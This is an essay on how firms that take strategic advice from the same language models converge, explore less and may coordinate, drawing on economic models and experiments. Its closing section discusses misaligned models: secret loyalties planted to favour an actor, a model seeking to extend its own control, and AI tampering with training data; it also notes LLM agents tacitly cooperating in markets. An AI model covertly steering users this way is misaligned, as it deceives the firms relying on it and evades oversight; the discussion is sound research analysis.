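Financial data give some hints of a common signal. UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift*, an article written by AI and edited by staff, describes research on companies whose filings an AI system could usefully explain to non-experts. After ChatGPT's release, small investors' trades in these companies became more aligned, while trading costs and the advantage of better-informed traders fell. These changes are consistent with many people reading the same explanation and learning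 from it, but they don't rule out imitation.

Meng and Chen propose a test of whether professional investors who use AI share a signal. If they do, the differences between their returns should be about as large in a crisis as in calm times. If debt drives their losses, the differences should grow, because some investors have to sell sooner than others. Among the managers they classed as AI users, the differences were 1.08 times as large under stress, which was not a significant change. Among the rest, they were 1.41 times as large. The result fits a shared signal, but it is only as reliable as their indirect method of identifying AI users.

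In real firms, these mechanisms will often operate in sequence. One chain may choose Raleigh on a model's advice, a second may copy it because the first usually chooses well, and a third may follow because its chief executive doesn't want to explain why it alone stayed out. A survey would then find only one AI user among the three, although the model had influenced all three decisions.

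## What an industry fails to learn when its firms search alike

Firms that share an adviser or copy one another try fewer things, so they learn less as a group. Exploration means trying options of uncertain value, which yields information as well as profit or loss. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) contrasted exploration with exploitation, which means refining and using what an organisation already knows. He argued that organisations tend to explore too little because the returns are less certain, come later and often go to others.

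### Why a failed test can be worth more to rivals

Suppose each of the ten grocery chains could test one of ten new store formats, such as a shop with a café or one without checkouts. Exactly one format will work, and all ten look equally promising. A test costs $1 million, and the working format would be worth $8 million to every chain that adopts it.

A single chain has a 10% chance of picking the right format, so a test is worth $800,000 to it on average, less than the test costs. If the other nine chains can copy a success, the same test is worth $8 million to the industry. Each chain would therefore rather wait for a rival to go first.

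Failures have value too. A chain that tests the wrong format loses $1 million, but nine rivals that were planning the same test can each save that much. The failure also improves the odds on the remaining formats. After three different formats have failed, each of the other seven has a 14% chance of being the right one. A test is then worth $1.14 million on average, which is more than it costs. Rivals benefit only if they find out what failed, and a chain that closes a test store may keep the reasons to itself.

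### Ten chains and ten formats

Now suppose that every chain has decided to run one test anyway. If each picks a format independently and at random, the chance that at least one of them picks the right one is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%.$$

If all ten instead follow one adviser that is right 30% of the time, each chain is three times as likely to succeed. But the industry tests only one format, so its chance of finding the right one drops to 30%.

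Which situation is better for the chains depends on how long they can use what they learn. Suppose the results become public after a year, and every chain then adopts the right format if anyone has found it. If nobody has, testing stops. Over $T$ years, including the test year, a chain that chose at random can expect $0.10+0.65(T-1)$ successful years. A chain that followed a shared adviser with accuracy $q$ can expect $qT$. The shared adviser is therefore better when

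$$q>0.65-\frac{0.55}{T}.$$

| Years the format stays useful, including the test year | Accuracy above which the shared adviser is better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 60% |
| Indefinitely | 65% |

An adviser that is right 30% of the time is better for the chains if the format is useful only in the test year, and worse if the format stays useful for two years or more.

Repeated testing also favours the independent chains, at least for several years. If they keep choosing at random among the untested formats, they have a 98% chance of finding the right one within two years. If the shared adviser also recommends an untested format after each failure, but has no idea which of the other nine is best, the chains that follow it have a 38% chance after two years and don't pass 65% until the sixth. If it keeps recommending the same format, their chance stays at 30%.

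The industry could avoid this loss and still take advice if its chains consulted different advisers. With ten advisers, each right 30% of the time and making independent errors, every chain would still have a 30% chance of success, and the industry would have a 97% chance of finding the format. Language models from different makers make correlated errors, so using several of them would raise the industry's chance by less.

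A shared adviser can also prompt a search that would not otherwise have happened. At the costs given earlier, a 10% chance of success did not justify a test, but a 30% chance is worth $2.4 million. If the chains would have tested nothing on their own, the adviser raises the industry's chance of success from zero to 30%.

### How slow learners and poor communication can help

March built a simple model of how an organisation and its members learn from each other. Reality consists of 30 facts, and each of 50 members starts with a random mixture of correct, incorrect and missing beliefs about them. The organisation also has a code, a set of official beliefs that starts out blank. In each period, two things happen:

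1. Members adopt the code's beliefs with some probability.
2. The code moves towards the majority view among members who are more accurate than it is.

Nobody checks the beliefs against reality. Eventually all the members and the code agree, whether or not they are right. They end up more accurate if members adopt the code slowly, because the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. A mixture of fast and slow learners also does better than a group in which everyone learns at the mixture's average speed. The slow learners contribute most of the useful variety, but the fast learners gain most from it, so members have little reason to learn slowly.

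March then let reality change by giving each fact a 2% chance of reversing in every period. Once everyone agreed, nobody could correct anything, and the code's accuracy eventually fell to that of guessing. The code stayed moderately accurate if newcomers with random beliefs replaced about 10% of the members in each period. The newcomers knew less than the people they replaced, but some of them were right where the code was wrong.

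A language model could act as this kind of code for an industry if managers adopted its advice and developers trained later versions on what the managers wrote. A chain that was slow to follow the model would then help keep later advice accurate. The comparison is loose, because grocers do check their beliefs against reality whenever they count sales.

In a 2007 simulation, David Lazer and Allan Friedman had agents work on a hard problem with many fairly good solutions. Each agent copied a contact's solution if it was better, and otherwise tried a small change to its own. Well-connected groups improved faster at first but soon settled on one solution. Poorly connected groups kept several different solutions for longer and found better ones in the end.

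Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, describes four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who favour the new treatment test it. The other two work on the old one and learn nothing about the new one from that work.

Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each test has a 40% chance of coming out against the treatment if it is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. When all four researchers see both results, their probabilities that the treatment is better fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, and nobody tests it again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at 56% and run another test.

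The four researchers' starting probabilities average just under 50%. If a shared adviser had given all four that figure and they had believed it, nobody would have run the first test.

In Zollman's simulations, researchers who heard from only two neighbours settled on the better treatment more often than researchers who all heard from each other, but took much longer. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that this advantage exists only when learning is especially hard because there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the two options are almost equally good. Zollman had used success rates of 50% and 50.1%. In easier conditions, less communication only slowed everyone down.

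Ten grocery chains that each open a few stores a year meet the first two conditions, but one format can be much better than another, so these simulations only weakly support keeping results secret. The case for varied choices is stronger, because the independent chains in the ten-format example share every result and still find the right format more often.

### When one adviser learns from everyone

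Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to algorithmic monoculture. In their model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two options with unknown success rates. Everyone starts with the same small sample of results and picks whichever option has the better record. Under monoculture, each person also sees all the earlier results, while without it, people are split into groups and see only the earlier results from their own group.

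Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, monoculture is more likely to leave society unable to identify the better option, even if someone eventually combines all the data.

An unlucky start shows why. Suppose format A works in 60% of towns and format B in 50%, but in the first three tests of each, A succeeded once and B twice. Everyone now chooses B. They will try A again only if B's success rate drops below one third. This happens when B's new failures exceed twice its new successes by at least four. So each failure moves B one step towards that point, and each success moves it two steps back. If $x$ is the chance of ever getting one step closer, then

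$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12x^3,$$

which gives $x\approx 0.618$. The chance of ever getting four steps closer is $x^4$, or about 15%. A single pool of users therefore has a 15% chance of giving A another try. With ten separate groups, the chance that at least one of them does so is 79%.

Among other qualifications, Hedden and Raghavan note that Google, Netflix and LinkedIn already experiment by sometimes showing options they rate lower. These companies may be a poor guide to strategic advice, because Netflix soon learns what people watched, while a model's developer may never learn whether a store in Raleigh made money.

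They also point out that a little randomness, or a few users who ignore the advice, can provide enough exploration for everyone. Language models have some randomness built in. If the shared adviser in the ten-format example gave its favourite to each chain only 60% of the time and otherwise named one of the other nine at random, the industry's chance of finding the right format would rise from 30% to 56%. But each chain's own chance would fall from 30% to 21%, so a firm that wants the best available answer would presumably prefer an adviser without the randomness.

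Some markets also force firms to explore. When one employer hires a candidate, the next has to choose someone else. But in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms with different starting information still hired better people and learned more than firms that shared the same information. (An adviser that pooled all the firms' information did better still on hiring and about as well on learning.)

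### How a decent option can end the search

Accurate information can also reduce exploration. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game in which five players choose among five projects. Each project has a 20% chance of paying 15 and a 10% chance of paying 6, and otherwise pays nothing. Everyone chooses twice and sees all the first-round results before the second round. Players who choose the same project each get the full payment.

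The players start with no information, and each tries one project. In 67% of games, they find a project that pays 15. Each player earns an average of 14.6 over the two rounds.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project pays 6. An unknown project pays 3.6 on average, so a player who tries one gives up 2.4 in the first round for a 20% chance of earning an extra 9 in the second, which is worth only 1.8. All five players therefore choose the known project twice and earn 12 each. They are all worse off than they would be without the information, even though it is correct and they use it sensibly.

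Hoelzemann and colleagues ran a similar game with 180 people, who searched for gems hidden in five mountains. When the players knew where a medium-value gem was, they were 56% less likely to find the most valuable kind, and their total earnings were about 5% lower. The effect was weaker when only three players could profit from the same mountain, and it disappeared when only one could.

The researchers found the same pattern in the search for genes that cause disease. In 1982, a study found a moderate link between a gene and Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol. The finding drew attention away from other candidates, and scientists didn't identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, had a similar number of publications, but the early leads were weak. Scientists searched more widely and found its cause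 in 1991.

Among 3,864 diseases, those with a promising but second-rate gene discovered before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough than those with only weak early leads. The average delay was 2.8 years. Early leads are not random, so the researchers also ran an analysis based on the fact that some human genes are cheaper to study because mice have them too. It supported the same conclusion.

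A language model that recommends a proven, moderately profitable format to every grocery chain could have the same effect, even if the recommendation is sound. This is an extrapolation, since the evidence from genetics is about published findings rather than advice from a model.

Matteo Tranchero, one of the four researchers, studied how drug companies respond to genome-wide association studies, which scan people's DNA for variants linked to a disease. The studies led companies to invest more, but about a third of that money went to false leads. Companies with expertise in the area made fewer and better investments than those without it, and were less likely to pursue false leads. If strategists behave like these companies, those who know their market well should be less likely to follow the same wrong recommendation as everyone else.

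### What happened to the range of scientific topics

Collective search is easier to observe in science than in business, because researchers publish what they work on. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. But batches of AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than batches of other papers, measured by the spread of their embeddings.

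AI-assisted papers clustered in areas with plenty of data, and a topic's popularity and funding explained little of the clustering. Papers that built on an AI-assisted paper also cited one another 22% less often. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many people work on the same topic but take little notice of each other.

The study is limited evidence about language models. Most of the AI it covered was older machine learning, which needs large datasets, whereas a strategist can ask ChatGPT about a market with hardly any data. AI-assisted papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole by much. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

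*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examines whole fields and finds little sign that language models have narrowed them. After 2022, the diversity of topics hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but at an almost constant rate, and the paper attributes this decline to computer scientists concentrating on subjects such as deep learning. It also fell in the health and life sciences, and faster after 2022, but much of that decline came from journals adopting a standard format. When the researchers removed 105 boilerplate terms, the trend looked much more like those in physics and mathematics.

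AI use may even help researchers explore. According to *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), papers that involve AI tend to be more novel and more cited, though this depends on how researchers use it. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) suggests that language models could make it easier for scientists to enter a new field by helping with unfamiliar literature, terminology and code. A grocer considering its first pharmacy could get similar help.

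### New moves in Go

Novelty does not guarantee variety, because everyone can adopt the same new idea. The longest record of this comes from the board game Go. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in March 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Their decisions improved significantly after programs like AlphaGo appeared, and more novel play may explain part of the improvement.

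Go players could study AI programs' games and try moves that tradition had taught them to avoid. This is good evidence that AI can help experts escape old habits. But *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) cites other research that found that play converged on fewer patterns, and that openings changed rapidly and then settled down.

*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, compares these changes with four centuries of recorded games and concludes that the disruption was modest and brief. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before AlphaGo, so AI can't have started the decline. Variety fell as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones, which fits what Lazer and Friedman found about well-connected networks.

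Go players also get much clearer feedback than companies do. A program can evaluate a move within seconds, and a game soon has a winner. If a model recommended an unusual store format, a chain might need years to find out whether it worked.

### Cheaper tests and new firms

AI could also increase exploration by making tests cheaper. In the first example, a test cost $1 million and was worth $800,000 to the chain that ran it. If AI halved the cost, every chain would have a reason to run one. The saving would probably be smaller for a supermarket than for a software company, because a supermarket still has to pay for rent and staff.

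Lower costs also let more firms enter. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) compared American industries by the share of their work that people do with generative AI. After ChatGPT's release, start-up formation in the more exposed industries rose by 20% relative to the less exposed ones. The growth reached regions with little venture capital and few specialised workers, so founders may have come from more varied backgrounds.

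Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, found a similar rise in more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products. People working alone accounted for a disproportionate share of the growth, much of which came from experiments that required little commitment. Teams increasingly dominated the top of the site's rankings. Small experiments can still be useful to an industry, because even a failed product shows others what customers don't want.

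How much newcomers help depends on where they get their ideas. If all ten chains follow the adviser that is right 30% of the time, seven newcomers choosing formats at random would raise the industry's chance of finding the right format from 30% to 67%, about the same as if the ten chains had chosen independently. If the newcomers followed the same adviser, the chance would stay at 30%.

Neither study of entry measured whether the new firms' ideas were more varied. Bena and colleagues report that a growing share of the start-ups offer AI products and services. Language models also included AI in nearly every list of start-up ideas that Trabelsi and colleagues requested. This overlap doesn't show that founders took the models' advice, because many founders would be drawn to a major new technology anyway.

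## Whether competition pushes firms apart again

Many economists would expect shared advice to make firms alike only for a while. When rivals crowd into one market, profits there fall, which gives some of them a reason to move to a less crowded one. A grocery chain with nine competitors in Raleigh, for example, should consider Tulsa if fewer chains compete there.

Competition pushes firms apart again only if being different is profitable, firms realise that they are about to make the same choice, and they are able to choose differently.

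### Two firms and two markets

Suppose two grocery chains each choose one of two cities without seeing the other's choice. The larger city yields 10 in profit and the smaller yields 6. If both chains enter the same city, they split its profit.

| | Second chain enters the larger city | Second chain enters the smaller city |
|---|---|---|
| **First chain enters the larger city** | 5 and 5 | 10 and 6 |
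| **First chain enters the smaller city** | 6 and 10 | 3 and 3 |

The two chains earn a combined 16 if they open in different cities. If a language model leads both to choose the larger city, they earn a combined 10, and nobody serves the smaller one.

A chain that expects its rival in the larger city earns slightly more by choosing the smaller one (6) than by following (5). If the smaller city were worth less than 5, both chains would choose the larger one even if they knew each other's plans. More rivals strengthen the incentive to spread out. With ten chains, six would choose the larger city and four the smaller, and one would choose the smaller city even if it were worth only 2.

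Timing also affects whether the chains choose different cities. If one chain signs its leases first, the other can see them and go to the smaller city. If both sign in the same week, they learn too late that they chose the same city. Moving would then raise a chain's profit from 5 to 6, so neither will move if breaking its leases costs more than that gain.

Suppose instead that both chains suspect in advance that they have asked the same model. This doesn't tell them which one should go elsewhere. If each assumes that the other will follow the advice, both go to the smaller city and earn 3 each. With nothing to tell them apart, they can only randomise. Let $p$ be the probability that a chain enters the larger city. Neither chain can gain by changing its odds when the two cities offer the same expected profit:

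$$5p+10(1-p)=6p+3(1-p),$$

which gives $p=7/8$. Economists call this the mixed equilibrium. Both chains end up in the larger city 77% of the time, and they avoid each other only 22% of the time. Their expected total is 11.25, not much better than the 10 they earn by following the same advice. If they had to use the same odds but could agree on them beforehand, they would choose $p=5/8$ and earn 12.25.

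### One adviser for both firms

An adviser to both chains could do much better by tossing a coin to decide which chain goes to which city, and the chains would not need to speak to each other. Each would expect to earn 8, and neither could gain by ignoring the advice.

This raises a question for competition law because most countries prohibit rivals from agreeing to divide up markets, and authorities treat the offence much like price fixing. A chain that follows a model's advice hasn't obviously agreed to anything, but a court might ask whether it knew the model was steering its rival elsewhere. Shoppers in both cities get a new store, but each chain faces one fewer competitor and may charge more.

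Whether a model's developer would want to coordinate its customers is a separate question. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses advisers that each guide many clients and try to maximise those clients' total payoff. In a single round, shared advice changes the outcome only if one adviser has clients on more than one side of the same interaction. If one adviser served only retailers and another only their suppliers, the possible outcomes would be the same as with no advisers.

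An adviser with clients on both sides has a reason to stop them from hurting each other. One example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by undercutting the other but both lose if both do it. An adviser with 90% of the clients tells them to hold back, and a rival with the other 10% tells its clients to undercut. The large adviser's clients lose 2.3 on average and the small one's lose 0.4, so a large market share can be a disadvantage. If the game repeats, though, rival advisers can sustain cooperation among all their clients, which means higher prices for customers when those clients are competitors setting prices.

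Shaki and colleagues present this as a possible future, since developers now typically train models to give each user a useful answer. But models may restrain competition even when nobody designed them to. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents choosing how much to produce in a Cournot market tended to cooperate when they had the opportunity, much like those in the experiments described earlier.

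### Models told to choose differently

Ballestero and colleagues tested whether people and models can avoid each other's answers without a coordinator. In the version of their experiment described earlier, participants could give any valid answer. In another version, they would be rewarded only if their answer differed from a partner's. People could earn a $1 bonus, while the models were only told in their instructions that there would be one.

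| Pair | Agreement rate, any valid answer | Agreement rate, rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 3.5% |
| Two different models | 37% | 9% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 27% |

The models responded to the incentive, but copies of the same model still gave matching answers nearly eight times as often as people did. The models' written reasoning usually included the point that an obscure answer was best. Copies that reason in the same way can easily arrive at the same obscure answer.

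The average covers 16 models, whose results varied widely. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time and copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%, but copies of Google's small open model Gemma 3 matched 93% of the time. Models that reason step by step before answering did better than the rest.

Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to make copies diverge:

- **Temperature.** This setting controls how random a model's choice of words is. The lowest setting made copies match significantly more often. The highest made them match less, but the difference could be chance, and people still did better.
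- **Personas.** Giving each copy the age, job and other traits of a real participant brought the results closer to those of people without closing the gap. It did not help pairs of different models.
- **Knowing the partner.** Telling a model that it faced an identical copy made little difference on average, although it helped models that don't reason step by step.
- **Listing first.** When models wrote out up to 100 valid answers and then picked one at random, copies matched 12% of the time and different models 4%.

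The last result shows that the models had enough answers available but didn't use them well. However, an obscure colour is as good an answer as a common one, whereas cities are rarely equally good locations for a supermarket. A chain that picked at random from a hundred cities would avoid its rivals but probably lose money.

The models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at making different choices from each other. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of copies of the same model play one round of various games without communicating, and told each copy that the other player was the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 equivalent to the game's worst symmetric equilibrium. In games that rewarded different choices, GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, while several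 small open models scored below −0.5.

Two copies that follow the same rule can't come close to a perfect score in such a game. In the two-city example, they could earn at most 12.25 out of 16. The stronger models must therefore have found some difference between their positions. They may have used the labels "Player 1" and "Player 2", although Sinishaw and colleagues also write that the copies had no player number to break the tie. Real chains differ in more obvious ways, such as size or warehouse location, and a capable model could use those differences if it knew about both firms.

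Success in two-player games may not carry over to games with more players. In games with four to six players where crowding reduced everyone's payoff, most of the small models did worse than the equilibrium, and adding a third option made the results worse still. The two strongest models were not tested in these larger games because of the cost. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) gives another reason for doubt, finding that more capable models can make the collective result worse when agents compete for a limited resource.

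### How far rivalry restores variety

*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) analyses a general version of the two-city game. All firms use the same AI tool and want the same thing from it. The tool ranks the options from best to worst. A firm can spread its choices more widely by changing the prompt or the temperature, but it can't change the ranking. Firms that pick the same option each get less than its full value.

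Raghavan proves that firms' choices become more varied when there are more rivals or a harsher penalty for crowding. In the two-city game, a single chain always chooses the larger city. With two chains, the probability of choosing it is 88%, and with ten it is about 63%.

Competition still produces less variety than would be best for the firms as a group. When a chain enters the larger city, it counts the 5 it will earn there but ignores the 5 it takes from its rival. Two chains acting separately therefore each choose the larger city with probability 7/8, when 5/8 would earn them more. As in the hiring models, any equilibrium still delivers at least half of the best possible value.

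Raghavan tested the model with Scattergories, a word game in which players name, for example, a fish beginning with S, and do best if nobody else gives the same answer. Each simulated player used one of six small open language models and chose its temperature. As the number of players rose, they did best at higher temperatures, which produced more varied answers.

The best model also changed with the amount of competition. A single player did best with Llama 3.1, which gave a valid answer 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Phi-3.5. But Phi-3.5 gave a wider range of correct answers, and in larger games most players preferred it. A firm that chooses a model by its benchmark score may therefore pick one that works poorly against rivals using the same model. In a second experiment, players used image generators to design app icons. The generator that was best on its own did not take the whole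 market, and the icons became more varied as players joined.

These results support the claim that rivalry encourages variety, but under the favourable assumption that firms know what each option is worth and how many rivals they face. A real chain choosing a city has only rough estimates of what each one is worth, and it may not know how many others are considering the same move.

### When originality becomes more expensive

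Turegeldinova, Amralinova and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion from different assumptions in *AI as a Centripetal Technology*. In their model, two firms each choose a position on a line of possible styles and then set prices. The style that AI produces by default, called the template, is in the middle of the line, and a firm pays more the further it moves from it.

Let $t$ be how much customers dislike a product that doesn't match their taste, and $\kappa$ how steeply the cost of originality rises. Each unit costs $c$ to make, and $F$ is the fixed cost of using AI. The distance between the firms, their price and each firm's profit are then

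$$d=\frac{t}{\kappa},\qquad \text{price}=c+\frac{t^2}{\kappa},\qquad \text{profit}=\frac{t^2}{4\kappa}-F.$$

Turegeldinova and colleagues assume that as AI improves, products feel more alike to customers (lower $t$), originality becomes more expensive (higher $\kappa$), production gets cheaper and the fixed cost rises. Suppose $t$ falls from 2 to 1 and $\kappa$ rises from 4 to 5. The distance between the firms shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2, and the margin on each unit from 1 to 0.2. Profit before the fixed cost falls from 0.25 to 0.05. (The formula for distance treats the firms as if they chose it together. If each chose its own position, they would end up even closer, but AI would have the same direction of effect.)

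Customers gain from the lower prices at first. Eventually, profits no longer cover the fixed cost and the market can't support even two firms. Firms also adopt more AI than is good for them as a group, because each one considers its own savings but not how much its adoption reduces the differences between products. This resembles the trap in the hiring model.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions about $t$ and $\kappa$, which the paper does not test. It does cite suggestive evidence from restaurants' social media posts, which became more alike when restaurants had access to ChatGPT. When Italy banned ChatGPT in April 2023, measures of similarity among the affected restaurants' posts fell by 2% to 15%, and customers engaged with the posts more. Being different therefore seems to have helped the restaurants, yet they had not made their posts more distinct on their own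 before the ban. But they had had access to ChatGPT for only a few months, and the study concerned their marketing rather than their menus.

Which of the two models fits better depends on how much it costs a firm to differ from its competitors. Planning a store in Boise costs about as much as planning one in Raleigh, so crowding in Raleigh should push some chains to Boise, as in Raghavan's model. Developing an unusual store format takes more work than copying a standard one. If AI makes the standard format much cheaper and does little for the unusual one, more chains will choose the standard format. Nobody has measured whether AI has this uneven effect. On Kaggle, where an unusual method can win a prize, methods converged much less than wording did.

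### Start-up funding

Funding offers indirect evidence on whether similarity hurts firms, because investors have reason to care whether rivals can easily copy a company. *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?* (Impink and Wright, 2025) compared software start-ups that used open-source generative AI in openly developed products with similar start-ups that did not. The AI users raised about 15% less money, and the gap was larger in competitive markets with many similar adopters. But start-ups that aimed at broad markets and adopted AI within six months of its release raised about 30% more.

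One would expect this pattern if AI gives an advantage only until rivals have it too. It also suggests that similarity hurts competing firms, which is the first premise of the self-correction argument. The study did not measure whether the start-ups then became more different from one another.

Other explanations are possible. Start-ups that develop in the open let rivals see their code, so investors may have been worried about openness more than about AI. Start-ups that use AI may also need less money. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, investors who concentrate on industries heavily affected by AI make first investments that are about 12% smaller and make about 8% more of them. Although the researchers matched similar start-ups, the adopters may still have differed in ways the researchers did not observe.

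*Generative AI and Firm-level Productivity* (2024) found that software start-ups affected by the release of GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant that anyone could buy, obtained their first funding about 20% sooner than comparable ones. The paper argues that a widely available tool can still give a company an advantage if it complements the company's existing skills. The two findings are compatible, since a start-up can raise money sooner and still raise less of it.

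### A freight market that responds to crowding

Most experiments on shared advice stop once the models have chosen. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates what happens afterwards in a road freight market. Each day for 30 days, 50 companies with goods to ship used a language model to choose three of 20 carriers in order of preference. Carriers had limited capacity, and if one was full, the load went to the shipper's next choice. Carriers raised their prices when demand exceeded capacity and cut them when demand fell below it.

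On the first day, between 14 and 37 of the 50 shippers put the same carrier first, depending on the run. The three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on average. Demand then spread out, and the top three's share settled at 42%. In the most crowded run, the first-day favourite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. New carriers without customer ratings also won business when the popular ones were full or expensive.

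Competition therefore undid much of the convergence, but it also raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight and halved the shippers' surplus, meaning the value of the service minus what they paid. Some convergence remained, since random choices would have given the top three carriers only 18%.

Price increases set the speed of the correction. When prices adjusted more slowly, the favourite carrier lost customers more slowly but ended up with about the same share. Capacity limits caused most of the correction, because a full carrier can't take another load.

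Ezaki and colleagues also varied what the shippers could see and which models they used:

- **Shorter lists.** When GPT shippers each saw a random selection of ten or fewer carriers, the top three's final share was 26% to 31%. When they saw all 20, it was 43%. With short lists, most shippers couldn't choose the favourite because they didn't see it.
- **Different models.** Splitting the shippers among GPT, Claude and Gemini lowered the share from 46% to 41%, which could be chance. For a given set of carriers, all three models most often put the same one first. But when every shipper used Claude, the final share stayed between 25% and 31% however long the list was.
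- **Remaining capacity.** Showing how much room each carrier had left lowered the share to 29% and roughly doubled the shippers' surplus, because the crowd never formed.

All 50 shippers used the same prompt template and differed only in their stated priority, so the researchers describe the first-day crowding as an upper bound. Shippers also choose again every day, so the correction is probably faster than it would be among grocery chains with long leases.

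A carrier turns away a load it has no room for, but all ten chains could open in Raleigh if they found sites, and each would learn of the crowding through lower profits. A public register of planned stores would be the nearest equivalent to a carrier showing its remaining capacity. It would help chains avoid each other, but could also make it easier for them to divide cities among themselves.

### Private data and distinctive resources

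Firms can also diverge without considering their rivals, if their own circumstances favor different choices. Suppose one of the two chains has a warehouse near the smaller city, which makes that city worth 11 to it instead of 6. A model that is given this information and recommends the more profitable city to each chain will send them to different cities, and they will earn 21 together.

The private fact has to matter enough to change the ranking. If the warehouse raised the smaller city's value only to 9, the same model would still send both chains to the larger city, where they would earn 10 together instead of the 19 they could have earned by choosing different cities. A chain can therefore give a model accurate data about itself and still receive the same advice as its rival.

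The earlier experiments on product ideas and on strategic questions had conflicting results on how much such details matter. Raghavan tried ten additional prompts in Scattergories, some asking for creative answers that nobody else would think of. Changing the prompt altered a model's ranking of answers much less than changing the model did. None of these prompts contained real private data, and Raghavan acknowledges that very detailed prompts or personal information could make a larger difference.

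The value of private data depends on whether it contains something that rivals don't know. Ten grocery chains may each hold millions of confidential sales records that all show the same thing, such as rising demand for ready meals. Data on an unusual group of customers, or on a store format that no rival has tried, would do more to set a chain apart. Raghavan similarly argues that exclusive data can be especially valuable to model developers if it lets their model produce good answers that other models don't.

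Firms that get identical advice may still choose different strategies if they own different resources. If ten grocery chains all get advice from a model to sell more fresh fish, the chain that owns a fish market can do it more cheaply than the others, who may decide against it. A rival can subscribe to the same model in minutes but would need years to build a warehouse or an experienced team.

Some firms have more of these resources than others. *The Role of Complementary Technical Asset in Scaling* (Impink, 2026) finds that where data is central to production, the need to invest in processes no longer keeps AI start-ups from entering, but that resources controlled by established firms influence whether the start-ups grow and how their owners eventually sell or close them. If the same holds for strategic advice, a large chain with decades of sales records could get recommendations that fit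 its situation, while a newcomer with little data would get much the same generic answer as other newcomers.

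## One misaligned model influencing many firms at once

Competition and private resources weaken a model's influence on strategy but don't always eliminate it. In the freight simulation, the three favourite carriers ended with more than twice the share expected from random choices. Such a weak influence matters more if it serves someone's purpose, or if the model has a goal that nobody intended.

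A misaligned model pursues, or is disposed to pursue, goals that its developers and users did not intend. If thousands of firms consulted such a model, it might shift an economy's spending while giving each firm advice that looked sensible.

### Accidents, planted leanings and a model's own ends

Suppose the grocery chains can buy refrigerators from two equally good suppliers, Arctic and Boreal, and a language model keeps recommending Arctic. There are three possible explanations:

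- **An accidental leaning.** Arctic appears more often than Boreal in the text that the model learned from. Nobody intended the result.
- **A planted leaning.** Someone at the developer, or an intruder, trained the model to favour Arctic and kept this secret.
- **A model with its own ends.** Arctic's refrigerators run on software that uses the same model, and during training the model acquired a disposition to extend its own control.

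The advice could be identical in all three cases, but new facts would affect it differently. If Arctic switched its refrigerators to a rival's model, a model that sought control would no longer have a reason to recommend them. An accidental or planted leaning toward them would probably continue.

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, study leanings planted in a model to serve a particular actor, such as a government, a company or an executive. They call such a leaning a secret loyalty if the model's operators, auditors and users don't know about it. Some secret loyalties would appear only in narrow circumstances and lead to one fixed action. With a broader loyalty, the model would judge for itself when and how to help the actor.

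A model can appear loyal to someone even if nobody intended it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by Kwon and colleagues, reports that in July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI, which Musk founded, said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it.

A misaligned model could also do the tampering. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists nation states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems as possible tamperers, and notes that an AI system may have direct access to the infrastructure and data used for training.

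How many models share a bias depends on its source. Trabelsi and colleagues found that all 11 models they tested overestimated AI, an accidental bias. A deliberately planted bias would probably affect only one developer's models, according to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 essay, because no one person or government is likely to infiltrate every leading company. Misalignment may be more widespread, since every developer could fail to align its models if doing so is very hard. But misaligned models wouldn't necessarily have the same goals, so they could push firms toward different strategies.

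### The arithmetic of influence

Three quantities determine how far one model shifts an industry's spending:

$$\text{shift}=u\times f\times t.$$

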